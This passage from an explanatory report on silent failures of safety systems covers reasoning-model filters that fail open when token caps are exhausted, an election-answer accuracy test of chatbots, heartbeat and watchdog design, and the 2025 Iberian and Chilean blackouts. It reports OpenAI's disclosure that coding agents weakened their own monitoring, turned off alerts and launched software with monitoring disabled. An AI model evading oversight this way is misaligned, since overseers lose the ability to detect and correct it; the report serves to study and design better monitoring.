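A similar failure can occur when a language model serves as a filter. A program sends the model text and requests a risk score between 0 and 1. Some models, called reasoning models, work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. This text counts toward the program's cap on tokens (short chunks of text) per reply. If the reasoning uses up the whole cap, the model returns an empty answer. The program still needs a score, so it may fill in a default.

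In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured how often this happens by giving 100 prompts, half of them harmless, to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a cap of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score for any prompt, because hidden reasoning used all 16 tokens every time. With a cap of 500, o3 and o4-mini scored all 100 prompts and Gemini scored 99, so the prompts and instructions were not the problem.

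Leong then varied the cap for o3, set to its lowest level of reasoning effort, on simple harmless prompts. The share of valid scores followed an S-shaped curve:

share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.173 × (cap − 46)))

At 46 tokens the exponent is zero, so half of the answers are valid (the 95% confidence interval for this midpoint is 41 to 51 tokens). The curve is steep, rising from 15% valid answers at 36 tokens to 90% at 59, so lowering the cap slightly to save money could disable much of the filter. At 16 tokens the predicted share is about 0.5%, which is consistent with the zero that Leong observed.

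When a monitor returns no answer, the consequences depend on what the system records by default. Leong's own program recorded an empty answer as 1.0, the highest risk. In his first screening, 12 of 31 models therefore appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. He mistook the missing answers for the models' judgments and suspected a side effect of how their developers had trained them. He later retested nine of the 12, and one other model, with a cap of at least 200 tokens. All ten gave harmless prompts an average score of 0.0.

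A default of 0 would be more dangerous, because the filter would fail open and pass every prompt it could not score. The failure would also be harder to notice. The filter in the first section's example handled 9,876 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, an accuracy of 98.8%. A filter that never scores anything and records 0 each time would get all 9,900 harmless prompts right, an accuracy of 99.0%, and would show no errors in a quick trial with ordinary questions.

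Leong's experiment shows that a filter can fail completely in this way without returning an error message, but it doesn't show how common the failure is in real products. He presents the default of 0 as a hypothetical and has no data on how often companies use reasoning models as filters or set such tight caps. He measured the curve on one model with one scoring instruction and tried the other two models at only two caps.

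### Two incidents from autumn 2026

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) raises the possibility that some requests bypass a safeguard. It describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated. For Anthropic's Claude, it was one in three. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

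Anthropic told NPR that some key safeguards may not have been active in part of the test, which used the application programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results for the API and the web version in a separate internal study.

NPR does not report which safeguards Anthropic meant. One candidate is a banner in the consumer app, Claude.ai, that links to an independent voting guide whenever someone asks about registration, polling places or election dates (Financial Express, *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results*, 2026). The banner is part of the app, not the model, so programs that call the model directly presumably do not receive it. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) also list the banner in *AI Election Policy*, their survey of AI companies' election safeguards, but they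 did not test whether any of them work.

If inactive safeguards explain the errors, other companies that build voting tools on the API have the same problem and may not know it. But the safeguards in the web version made little difference to accuracy if the nonprofit's comparison is right. That comparison is the only direct evidence on this point, though NPR gives no figures from it. Some of the test may also have taken place before Claude started giving official voting information, a change Anthropic announced on 14 October for later that month.

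The other incident happened inside OpenAI, which disclosed on 20 October that AI agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened the monitoring it uses to detect misbehavior by its models. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

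It is therefore unclear whether this was an ordinary accident. Either way, it exposed a weakness in how OpenAI enforced its rules. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

The standard remedy for a monitor that stops working is to have it send a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. A separate device or program, called a watchdog timer, counts down and starts over whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the count reaches zero, the watchdog sounds an alarm or restarts the monitor. The continuous blocking tone between some pairs of relays, described in the first section, works on the same principle.

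Setting the countdown involves the usual trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. Suppose a program sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network randomly loses 1% of them. A 25-second watchdog goes off when two heartbeats in a row are missing, which would happen by chance almost once a day. A 35-second watchdog needs three in a row, so it would give a false alarm only about once every four months, but it would detect a real failure ten seconds later.

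A heartbeat's usefulness also depends on which part of the system sends it and who is alerted when it stops. FirstEnergy had automatic pages for failed servers, but the alarm program stalled 27 minutes before the first server failed, and the pages went to people who did not run the grid. A server sending heartbeats during those 27 minutes would have looked healthy even though the alarm program had stalled. A better design sends a test alarm through the alarm program every minute and has a separate device in the control room sound if the test alarm does not arrive.

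With such a device, FirstEnergy's operators would have known by about 14:16 that their alarms were dead, some 50 minutes before they lost the Harding-Chamberlin line. They could then have checked the lines by hand, although this is slow, or asked AEP and MISO what their data showed. The same test would have shown at 15:08 that the restart had not worked. The Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure and that FirstEnergy's was not. At MISO, a six-minute watchdog on the state estimator would have gone off soon after 13:00, when the analyst last ran it by hand. Without one, MISO did not discover the problem until 14:40.

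For a language model used as a filter, the equivalent is to record a missing answer as a fault. The program then has three possible results (harmful, harmless and no valid score) and never counts a missing answer as either of the first two. Leong also recommends treating empty answers as failures. The program should also check that each score is within the scale's range. Two of Leong's stored scores for harmless prompts were 5.0 and 1945.0, on a scale that ends at 1, because his program had misread the models' replies.

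Someone still has to decide what happens after a fault. The program could retry with a larger cap, send the text to a second filter or hold it back. OpenAI plans a strict version of this for its internal work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). It would require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload and automatically terminate any that fall short. A missing monitor would then stop the work, and someone would soon investigate. A grid company can't shut down the grid whenever its alarm computer fails, so it has to rely on a warning that reaches the operators.

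All of these checks can miss a monitor that is still running but producing wrong results. MISO had another program that tracked the load on selected groups of important lines. After Harding-Chamberlin tripped, this program kept producing results, but its model still showed the line in service, so it did not predict that losing Hanna-Juniper would cause an overload. Hanna-Juniper tripped 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin, and MISO learned of the overload from direct measurements.

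An AI filter that gave every prompt a score of 0.1 would still send its heartbeat signals on time and return valid numbers. To catch the fault, operators would have to send it prompts whose correct scores are already known or run statistical checks on its scores.

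## Why did load shedding not save Spain and Portugal in 2025?

The load shedding in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had none of these faults. Its relays were running, and they disconnected pumps and consumers in the planned order as the frequency fell. The whole peninsula still lost power less than ten seconds after the first relay acted, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity.

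ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's briefing on their findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. Load shedding could not stop it because the scheme responds to low frequency, while the power plants were disconnecting due to high voltage.

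### Why a lightly loaded line raises the voltage

Reactive power, the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields, moves back and forth through the grid twice in every cycle of the current. A coil stores energy in a magnetic field and then returns it. A capacitor stores energy in an electric field while the coil is returning it, and returns it while the coil is storing it, so each can supply the other. Engineers say that coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it, and they measure it in megavars. Voltage rises in a region that produces more reactive power than it absorbs and falls in a region with a shortage.

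A transmission line acts as both a coil and a capacitor, as Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which normally changes little during the day, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a lot. For example, a 400-kilovolt line that produces 60 megavars might absorb 90 when carrying 1,000 amperes (about 690 megawatts), for a net absorption of 30. At 500 amperes it would absorb a quarter as much, 22.5 megavars, and become a net source of 37.5. Disconnecting a power plant or a city can therefore raise the voltage just by reducing the current in the lines that served it.

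When demand is low, operators often switch off some lines so that the others carry more current and absorb more reactive power. On the morning of the blackout, Spain had switched off more than a quarter (by length) of its 400-kilovolt lines in the center and south for this purpose, according to figures in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026).

Large rotating generators can also adjust from moment to moment how much reactive power they absorb. So can the inverters that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, and Portugal uses them this way. Spain instead had most of its renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs about 20 megavars. If its output drops to 50 megawatts, it absorbs about 10, even if the voltage is rising and more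 absorption is needed. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used it.

### How the operators' remedies raised the voltage

At 12:03 and again at 12:19, the grid began to oscillate, meaning that generators in different regions sped up and slowed down against each other and power surged back and forth between them. The second was a well-known type in which generators in the Iberian Peninsula swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators in Spain and France had an agreed procedure for damping such oscillations, and it worked both times.

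Most of the remedies also raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, reconnected about ten lines to strengthen the grid, which spread the same power over more wires. It reduced exports to France, so less power flowed north across Spain. It also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped too low during the oscillations.

Few generators were available to absorb the surplus. According to the Spanish government's June 2025 report on the blackout, 11 thermal power units with a duty to regulate voltage were running at 12:30, the lowest number on any day that year. After the first oscillation, Red Eléctrica asked another unit in the south to start, but the unit was not ready in time.

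### From the first trip to the collapse

At 12:32 the oscillations were over and the voltage was within its limits. Then large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds, and absorbed less reactive power as they did so. Small wind and solar units together producing 208 megawatts also disconnected or reduced their output. Many rooftop solar systems apparently tripped on high voltage too, although grid operators could not monitor them directly. At the Olmedilla substation the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds.

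At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and without them the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side jumped from 418 to about 424 kilovolts. The frequency dipped but recovered in about three seconds, so the loss of generation was minor.

Nineteen seconds later, at 12:33:16, solar plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected. Another 928 megawatts followed at 12:33:17 in five provinces. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines to the north, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. At 12:33:18.4, about 21 seconds after the trip at Granada, a plant tripped at 443.8 kilovolts, more than Spanish rules required any plant to withstand. From then on, even plants with correct settings could be expected to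 trip.

Meanwhile, France was making up for the lost generation. Spain had been exporting power at 12:32, but by 12:33:19.6 it was importing a net 3,807 megawatts. The power that flows between two regions over alternating-current lines depends on how far the voltage wave in one lags the wave in the other. The flow is greatest at a lag of about 90 degrees and reverses past 180 degrees. The generators in Spain and Portugal had slowed so much that they lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, so this lag kept growing. Within one second, the flow had swung from import to an export of 5,587 megawatts, which pulled the frequency down further.

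Load shedding began during this swing, about 0.6 seconds after imports from France peaked. Relays first disconnect pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to pump water uphill, at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz. They then disconnect other consumers in six blocks between 49.0 and 48.0 hertz. The table shows the time and frequency of each step, taken from the Spanish government's report, alongside high voltage readings at plants or lines that tripped within about a third of a second of that step. Voltage varied by location, and some readings were lower.

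| Seconds after 12:33 | Frequency | Load shedding | Voltage, as a share of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2 | 49.5 Hz | First pumps | 116% |
| 20.6 | 49.0 Hz | First block of consumers | 114% |
| 21.4 | 48.4 Hz | Fourth block | 112% |
| 22.0 | 48.0 Hz | Sixth and last block | 116% |
| 23.1 | Below 47.8 Hz | Nothing left to shed | 121% |

All six load-shedding blocks reached their thresholds within a second and a half. The alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and the direct-current link, which was still exporting about 1,000 megawatts, shut down at 12:33:24. The last generator tripped at 12:33:29.7.

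### Did shedding make the voltage worse?

Load shedding can stop a fall in frequency only if the remaining power plants stay connected. In Spain they kept tripping on overvoltage, so the grid lost more supply after the relays disconnected each block of consumers.

The shedding had some effect on frequency. According to the Spanish government's report, the fall slowed markedly for about half a second after frequency passed the last threshold, which fits the disconnection of the last block of load. The fall then steepened again, probably because more generation had tripped. Spanish generators must be able to run for 30 minutes at frequencies down to 47.5 hertz, and the frequency did not fall below that until about 12:33:23. Most of the generation lost before then had therefore disconnected for some reason other than low frequency.

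Disconnecting consumers also unloads the lines that supply them, and many consumers have motors that absorb reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage. The investigators differ in how firmly they describe this:

- The Spanish government's report concludes that load shedding worked as designed, but that it probably could have aggravated the overvoltage by further reducing the load on the grid.
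- ENTSO-E's briefing states that load shedding could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". Its diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by "load & generators", but does not attribute this to the shedding.

Bialek, who draws on both investigations, is more definite. He writes that shedding made the overvoltage worse, but blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. This is plausible because the voltage was already above the level plants were required to withstand almost two seconds before the first pump disconnected. Without shedding, the voltage might have risen more slowly, but the frequency would have dropped faster.

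It is harder to say how much the shedding raised the voltage. The relays disconnected pumps using 2,037 megawatts and, by the third block, also about 1,400 megawatts of large consumers connected directly to the transmission grid. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that its defense systems activated as planned and that shedding on the transmission grid was correct, but says it lacks the information to assess shedding on the local distribution grids, which serve most homes and businesses. It also points out that these systems cannot contain an incident of this kind.

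Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the 472-page final report, supports the operator on the first point. It says the panel found that the defense plans in both countries performed as the rules required. This finding means the relays were not at fault, but it doesn't explain why the rules required nothing that would have helped.

Other measures against low frequency would probably have failed too. The UK Energy Research Centre, in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, quotes the panel's conclusion that the grid would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the kinetic energy in spinning generators that slows a fall in frequency. Many people had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia. The direct-current link to France could have supplied up to 3,000 megawatts more in a different operating mode, but the Spanish government doubted that this would have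 prevented the collapse.

Removing load raises the voltage, so shedding more consumers, or shedding them sooner, would have raised the voltage in Spain further in 2025. Load shedding suits incidents like the one in December 2001, when Spain came close to a collapse from low voltage because demand was high and there was too little reactive power near the consumers. More or earlier shedding might also have helped around Cleveland in 2003 and in the Czech Republic in July 2025, where part of the grid became isolated and collapsed despite load shedding because the gap between generation and demand was too large (ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026)).

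### Plants that tripped too early

Each plant has overvoltage relays that disconnect it before high voltage damages its equipment. Tripping protects the plant, but in this case it harmed the grid because each trip raised the voltage at other plants. The zone 3 relays in 2003 had a similar effect when they disconnected overloaded lines and shifted the power onto other lines.

Spanish rules left very little room between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The 400-kilovolt grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe has a limit of 420. Plants had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so the margin was zero for some and five kilovolts for others.

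Some plants disconnected before voltage reached the limit. The panel found that some overvoltage relays were set below the required threshold, and that others tripped instantly when they should have let a brief spike pass. It could not establish why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group disconnected.

The Granada transformer shows how hard it can be to judge whether a single trip was correct. Its relay, on the 220-kilovolt side, was set to trip at 242.5 kilovolts, about 110% of nominal. The relay recorded 242.97 kilovolts, so the transformer's owner told the Spanish government that the relay was correctly set and had worked properly. But Red Eléctrica measured only 424 kilovolts on the other side, which would normally correspond to about 233 kilovolts at the relay. The transformer has adjustable taps that change this ratio, and they may have reacted too slowly to the rising voltage.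 The owner had no exact record of the taps' position. Other recordings from the site showed no voltage above 108% of nominal.

The government concluded that the data were consistent with the relay tripping early. It also noted that the relay seemed to act without delay, although the rules required some of the plants behind it to withstand a short overvoltage. If the relay did trip early, its setting was a hidden failure that the rising voltage exposed. However, the log would look the same if the relay had worked as its owner intended.

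### Reactors that waited for a person

Shunt reactors were the most direct remedy for high voltage, but only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand, which meant noticing the rise, choosing a reactor and sending the command. The voltage at Olmedilla rose by 15 kilovolts in about a minute, and the main cascade was out of control 21 seconds later. In France, Bialek notes, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

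The conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than expected. Spanish rules required them to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, but set no standard for response speed and no financial penalty for missing the target. The panel found that several large generators fell short. The Spanish government reports that one unit in the south absorbed an amount unrelated to the voltage, and that some units at times produced reactive power when the voltage was already high.

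These weaknesses reinforced each other. More reactors or more responsive generators might have kept the voltage below the level at which badly set relays tripped. Better relay settings would have given the operators more time to connect reactors. The panel names no single root cause, though its simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Rouco calculates from simulations that at 12:30 on 28 April, the grid around the Carmona substation near Seville could lose 1,268 megawatts of renewable generation before the voltage rose uncontrollably. The first two large trips that day removed 1,082 megawatts, and the third group brought the total to 2,010. With the power stations that Red Eléctrica scheduled two days later, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia, the margin would have been 2,758 megawatts. Reversing the operators' switching of lines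 and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30 would have raised it to 2,964, although the oscillations might then have continued.

Rouco concludes that the lack of conventional generators in the south and center caused the blackout. Endesa and Iberdrola, two of Spain's largest power companies, commissioned his analysis and supplied the data, and his conclusion puts much of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica, which schedules extra generators to control voltage. His argument is consistent with the panel's finding that more reactive power could have prevented the cascade. He says less about the plants that tripped early or failed to absorb as much reactive power as they should have, some of which may belong to the same companies. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC, opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. The investigations had produced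 no results when Bialek's paper came out in August.

### What was silent about it

The defense plan had no response to a fast rise in voltage. This gap had stayed hidden, although the load shedding and the blackout that followed were obvious. It was a fault in the specification, so testing the relays could not have found it.

The usual measures of the grid's strength looked good on the day. Inertia averaged 2.3 seconds across the Spanish grid, above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends, though Rouco puts it at only 1.3 seconds in the south. More than 7,000 megawatts of reserve generation could have started within about 15 minutes. Nearly 3,000 megawatts of pumps were running and ready to disconnect. Spanish rules require the grid to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts after a short circuit. The three groups of trips came to only two-thirds of that, and even with the earlier reductions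 the total was about 2,700 megawatts.

These figures all measure whether the grid can replace lost power, not whether it can absorb the reactive power that a loss of generation leaves behind. If Rouco's simulation is right, a grid with ample protection against losing 3,000 megawatts could not withstand losing half as much in the wrong place.

Bialek writes that engineers usually focus on low rather than high voltage when they study voltage stability, because low voltage had caused the known collapses. Rules for solar and wind plants, for instance, require them to stay connected when a short circuit lowers the voltage.

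Spain had nevertheless shown many signs of trouble controlling high voltage. EPRI describes persistent overvoltage and frequent disconnections of both generation and demand before the blackout. On 22 and 24 April, the voltage at a substation in Extremadura swung by tens of kilovolts within minutes. According to testimony in Spain's lower house of parliament, some of the plants that tripped on overvoltage on 22 April tripped again in the first seconds of the blackout sequence on 28 April. The trade publication Enlit reports that ENTSO-E also found earlier cases in which generators and other grid users had not provided the expected reactive power.

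The failure was therefore only partly silent. People had evidence that voltage control was weak and that some plants disconnected too easily. Investigating each earlier disconnection might have exposed the wrong settings. But the defense plan itself gave no warning, because the earlier episodes ended before a collapse and never activated it.

Europe's incident classification scale also failed to flag the danger. A section of ENTSO-E's final report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), states that Spain's voltage was above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after more than 30 seconds, so Spain officially had none before the blackout, and neither did Portugal. France, which kept almost all of its supply, was the only country with a recorded overvoltage violation. The oscillations did not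 count as violations either.

The scale classifies incidents afterwards and does not trigger any protection, so a shorter time limit would not have saved the grid on 28 April. The limit does affect what people learn from less serious incidents. A similar spike that lasted 16 seconds and caused no blackout would not have been counted as a voltage violation in the statistics.

### Changing the defense plans

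The panel recommended that grid operators modernize their defense plans to detect fast voltage changes and oscillations and respond before existing measures fail. It also asked for load shedding that accounts for rooftop solar on the circuits it disconnects, live information on what each circuit is carrying, and regular joint exercises with distribution companies and power producers.

An automatic response to high voltage would have to work within seconds. The obvious first step is to connect shunt reactors, which the panel already wants to automate. A scheme might also hold off disconnecting consumers where the voltage is already high, but Bialek's account suggests that this would not have been enough on its own. The voltage dipped as well as rose during the oscillations, so a scheme that connected reactors on a brief peak could deepen the next dip. Its designers would have to choose a delay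 long enough to avoid reacting to the swings but short enough to stop a cascade like the one in 2025.

Most of the panel's other recommendations would make such a cascade less likely to start. The panel recommends that Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt limit, which would leave at least 15 kilovolts between normal operation and disconnection, and that renewable plants actively control voltage wherever possible. It also recommends that operators check the settings of overvoltage relays and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same plants disconnect during an emergency.

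Red Eléctrica tightened its operating standards after the blackout, and the minimum number of gas-fired units running in Andalusia changed significantly. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage, and by 2026 Spain had adopted further rules on voltage control. These changes address the cause of the cascade, but Bialek's August 2026 review of the reforms mentions no new defense plan that could stop a cascade already under way.

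The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. Other countries have reason to follow them, because overvoltage has caused a blackout elsewhere. Another ENTSO-E investigation found that it caused one in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

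## Why did Chile's protection fall short in 2025?

Load shedding could not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal because the voltage was too high. Chile's blackout two months earlier, on 25 February 2025, seemed much better suited to load shedding. The center and south of the country suddenly had too little generation, the frequency dropped, and relays disconnected consumers at the planned frequencies. The area still lost all power within about five seconds. Some of the disconnected circuits were supplying power to the grid at the time.

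El Mostrador's *SEC entrega primeras multas por el blackout del 25-F* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the people living between Arica, in the far north, and the island of Chiloé lost power. The blackout began when another kind of relay tripped a healthy transmission line while technicians were trying to restore a communication channel.

### Comparing the current at both ends of a line

Line differential protection uses a relay at each end of a line. Each relay measures the current at its end and sends the measurement to the other over a communication channel. On a healthy line, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other, so if 1,000 amperes enter, 1,000 leave and the difference is zero. During a short circuit on the line, current flows in from both ends and none comes out. If 4,000 amperes flow in from one end and 3,000 from the other, the difference between the current entering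 and leaving is 7,000 amperes, and both relays trip.

This method avoids the main weakness of distance relays. Heavy load does not look like a fault, because it raises the current equally at both ends. But the relays cannot compare the two currents without the channel.

They also have to compare measurements from the same instant, because the current alternates. Relays commonly do this by timing a message to the other relay and back, and assuming that each direction took half the time. If the message takes 5 milliseconds one way and 3 the other, the relays assume 4 each way and their measurements are 1 millisecond out of step. At 50 cycles a second, this creates a false difference of 31% of the load current. An error of 10 milliseconds, or half a cycle, makes the current seem to flow in at both ends, and the false difference is twice the load current. The relays therefore have to synchronize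 again when a lost channel returns, before they can safely trip.

### How a repair disconnected a healthy line

The line runs between the Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar substations and belongs to Interchile, a subsidiary of the Colombian company ISA. Its two 500-kilovolt circuits were carrying about 1,800 megawatts south, much of it from solar and wind plants. Each circuit had two sets of differential relays, the first using the main communication system and the second using a backup.

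At 13:35 the main communications module failed, which disabled the differential function in the first set of relays on both circuits. Interchile reported the failure to the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (the Coordinator), the independent body that runs Chile's grid. The company added that the backup was "fully operational" for both circuits, according to AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025). The Coordinator later told the regulator that it had kept the grid running normally because the protection was redundant and nobody had warned it of a possible misoperation.

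At 15:15:41, while Interchile's technicians were trying to restore the channel, the first set of relays resynchronized and tripped both circuits. The Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional's official study of the failure, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), found no fault on the line or on any other main equipment in the grid. The breaker at the southern end of one circuit closed again automatically 1.3 seconds after the trip, but the northern end was still open, so this did not reconnect the grid.

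Interchile called the trip unexpected and was still investigating its cause when the study came out in March. A timing error could explain the trip, though the study does not establish that one occurred. Each circuit was carrying roughly 1,040 amperes, so a 1-millisecond error would have produced a false difference of about 325 amperes. According to the study, Interchile had reported no similar failure at any of its installations in the previous 24 months.

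Interchile's message about the backup was accurate about dependability, since the second set of relays could still have cleared a real fault. But it gave no assurance about security, because either set could trip the line on its own, so a working second set could not stop the first from tripping it needlessly. The first set must have stayed connected to the breakers during the repair, because it opened them. Technicians can prevent this by opening a relay's test switches before working on it.

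The repair affected both circuits at once, which made a wrong trip far more serious. The Coordinator was following the usual standard of operating the grid to survive the loss of either circuit, but not both. Its study found that Interchile had worked on the protection without a permit and without telling the control center. The Coordinator argues that, with a warning, it could have taken precautions and kept the event from spreading. This is plausible, because it could have lowered the flow on the line first, but it was also defending its own conduct.

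### The grid splits in two

A weaker 220-kilovolt route ran alongside the line. It was already carrying about 210 megawatts and could not take on another 1,800. Power surged back and forth until relays disconnected this route too, about 1.6 seconds after the first trip, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* by Velar (2025), who manages electrical studies at the Coordinator.

The north now had too much generation, and its frequency rose above 51.6 hertz. Automatic schemes and the plants' own relays disconnected about 1,283 megawatts of generation, which brought the frequency back to normal, but the voltage stayed high. After about four minutes, overvoltage relays disconnected several large consumers and a device that had been helping control the voltage. The voltage climbed further, another 636 megawatts of generation tripped, and the north collapsed too.

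The south had lost about 2,000 megawatts of supply. Its ordinary load-shedding scheme has six stages between 49.0 and 48.3 hertz. A second scheme, for extreme contingencies, acts at 49.5 hertz if the frequency is falling fast enough. The conditions for every stage of both schemes were met. Velar's recordings show the frequency steadying briefly at 48.5 hertz, then falling at about 0.3 hertz per second to 47.5 hertz, where Chilean rules allow power plants to disconnect. More plants disconnected, and the rest of the south lost power.

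### When a feeder exports power

Load-shedding relays usually disconnect a whole feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a district or a group of businesses. This also disconnects any solar panels on the feeder, so the load on the grid falls only by the feeder's demand minus its own generation.

At night, disconnecting a feeder with 10 megawatts of demand relieves the grid by 10 megawatts. If rooftop solar is producing 7 megawatts, the grid is supplying only 3, so the relief is 3. If solar is producing 12 megawatts, the feeder is exporting 2, and disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 megawatts worse. The relay still records a correct operation, because it measured a low frequency and opened its breaker.

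Suppose planners expect to shed 100 megawatts by disconnecting ten such feeders. If six have no solar, three have 7 megawatts of solar each and one has 12, they will shed 60 + 9 − 2, or 67 megawatts. The logs will still record ten correct operations. A test that feeds each relay a false low-frequency signal would also miss the problem, because it checks the relay and not the flow on the feeder.

Chile's blackout began in mid-afternoon in summer. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the engineering association CIGRE, reports that more than 2,200 megawatts of solar generation was operating on local distribution grids. The Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional estimates that distributed generation reduced the load available for shedding by about 450 to 500 megawatts. Some feeders were exporting power, and disconnecting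 them removed 83.5 megawatts of supply. The distribution group CGE reported a contribution of minus 10.47 megawatts in the last stage of the extreme-contingency scheme.

The table compares the load that the Coordinator had instructed companies to shed in the south with what they reported.

| Load shedding in the south | Planned (MW) | Reported (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scheme, large customers | 550 | 228 | −322 |
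| Ordinary scheme, distribution companies | 1,493 | 1,253 | −240 |
| Extreme-contingency scheme | 672 | 1,017 | +345 |
| Total | 2,715 | 2,497 | −218 |

The study puts the overall shortfall at about 220 megawatts, or 8% of the plan. This figure is provisional because large customers that had reported no data accounted for 194 of the 322 megawatts missing from their part of the scheme, and some of them may have disconnected as planned. Other large customers reported shedding nothing, including the steelmaker Huachipato, which the plan had counted on for 70 megawatts. The study does not explain why, but the steelmaker may have been drawing no power at the time.

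The surplus in the extreme-contingency scheme is also uncertain. Almost all of it comes from one distribution company, Enel, and a later chapter of the study gives a surplus of only about 80 megawatts. That chapter seems to use Enel's figures for the ordinary scheme by mistake.

### Generators that disconnected early

Velar estimates that 1,450 megawatts of generation in the south disconnected earlier than expected. That is more than six times the net shortfall in load shedding and about three times the effect of distributed generation on that shortfall.

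Some plants had wrong settings. The relay at a power plant belonging to the paper company CMPC tripped at 48.5 hertz, one hertz above the limit in the rules. In the north, the Pampa Camarones solar plant had a relay set to trip after a tenth of a second at 48 hertz. According to the Coordinator's study, this relay followed its setting, but the operation was incorrect because the setting broke the rules. An unusually deep fall in frequency exposes hidden failures like these.

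These two plants were producing only 14.9 and 5.1 megawatts, so they explain very little of the collapse. In the study, the owner of the larger Nueva Renca plant was also told to correct its low-frequency settings. Velar reports that high voltage also caused generators to trip early, both before and after the grid split. Other plants stayed connected as required, including several hydroelectric units that stayed on until the frequency fell to 47 hertz.

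In some cases the investigators could not tell whether a relay had worked. The owner of the Bucalemu plant, for example, sent them recordings of a disturbance from nine days earlier. An independent report by academics from three Chilean universities found many such problems, including missing fault reports, late reports and recordings with the wrong time. Peña, writing in the newspaper *Diario Financiero* in August 2025, says the academics attributed the widespread breaches of the rules to weak penalties, limited action by the regulator or poor reporting by the Coordinator.

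### Could the south have survived?

The recordings show that the line tripped without a fault, the conditions for triggering the load-shedding stages were met, and generation disconnected as the frequency fell. Determining whether better protection would have prevented the blackout requires simulation. In March 2025 the Coordinator left open whether the missing load shedding had been decisive.

The university report went further. Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile led the work, which the Coordinator had commissioned. As Peña describes it, the report concluded that total collapse was avoidable under three conditions:

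- The load-shedding schemes disconnected only demand.
- Small distributed plants stayed connected throughout.
- Renewable plants in the north that could control their output reduced it as the frequency rose.

It also concluded that both halves of the grid would have remained stable if every generating unit had stayed connected and the emergency schemes had worked as instructed.

Velar and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026. They adjusted a computer model until it reproduced the recorded blackout, then ran it again with all generators following the rules and all emergency schemes working correctly. The grid still split in two, but they concluded that a system-wide collapse "could likely have been avoided".

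A rough calculation makes this plausible. How fast frequency falls depends on the shortage of power and on inertia. Assuming three seconds of inertia, a fall of 0.3 hertz per second corresponds to a shortage of 2 × 3 × 0.3 / 50, or 3.6% of the running capacity. If 6,000 megawatts was running, the shortage during the final slide was about 216 megawatts. The true inertia and capacity could change this figure substantially, but the shortage was probably much smaller than the 1,450 megawatts that had disconnected early.

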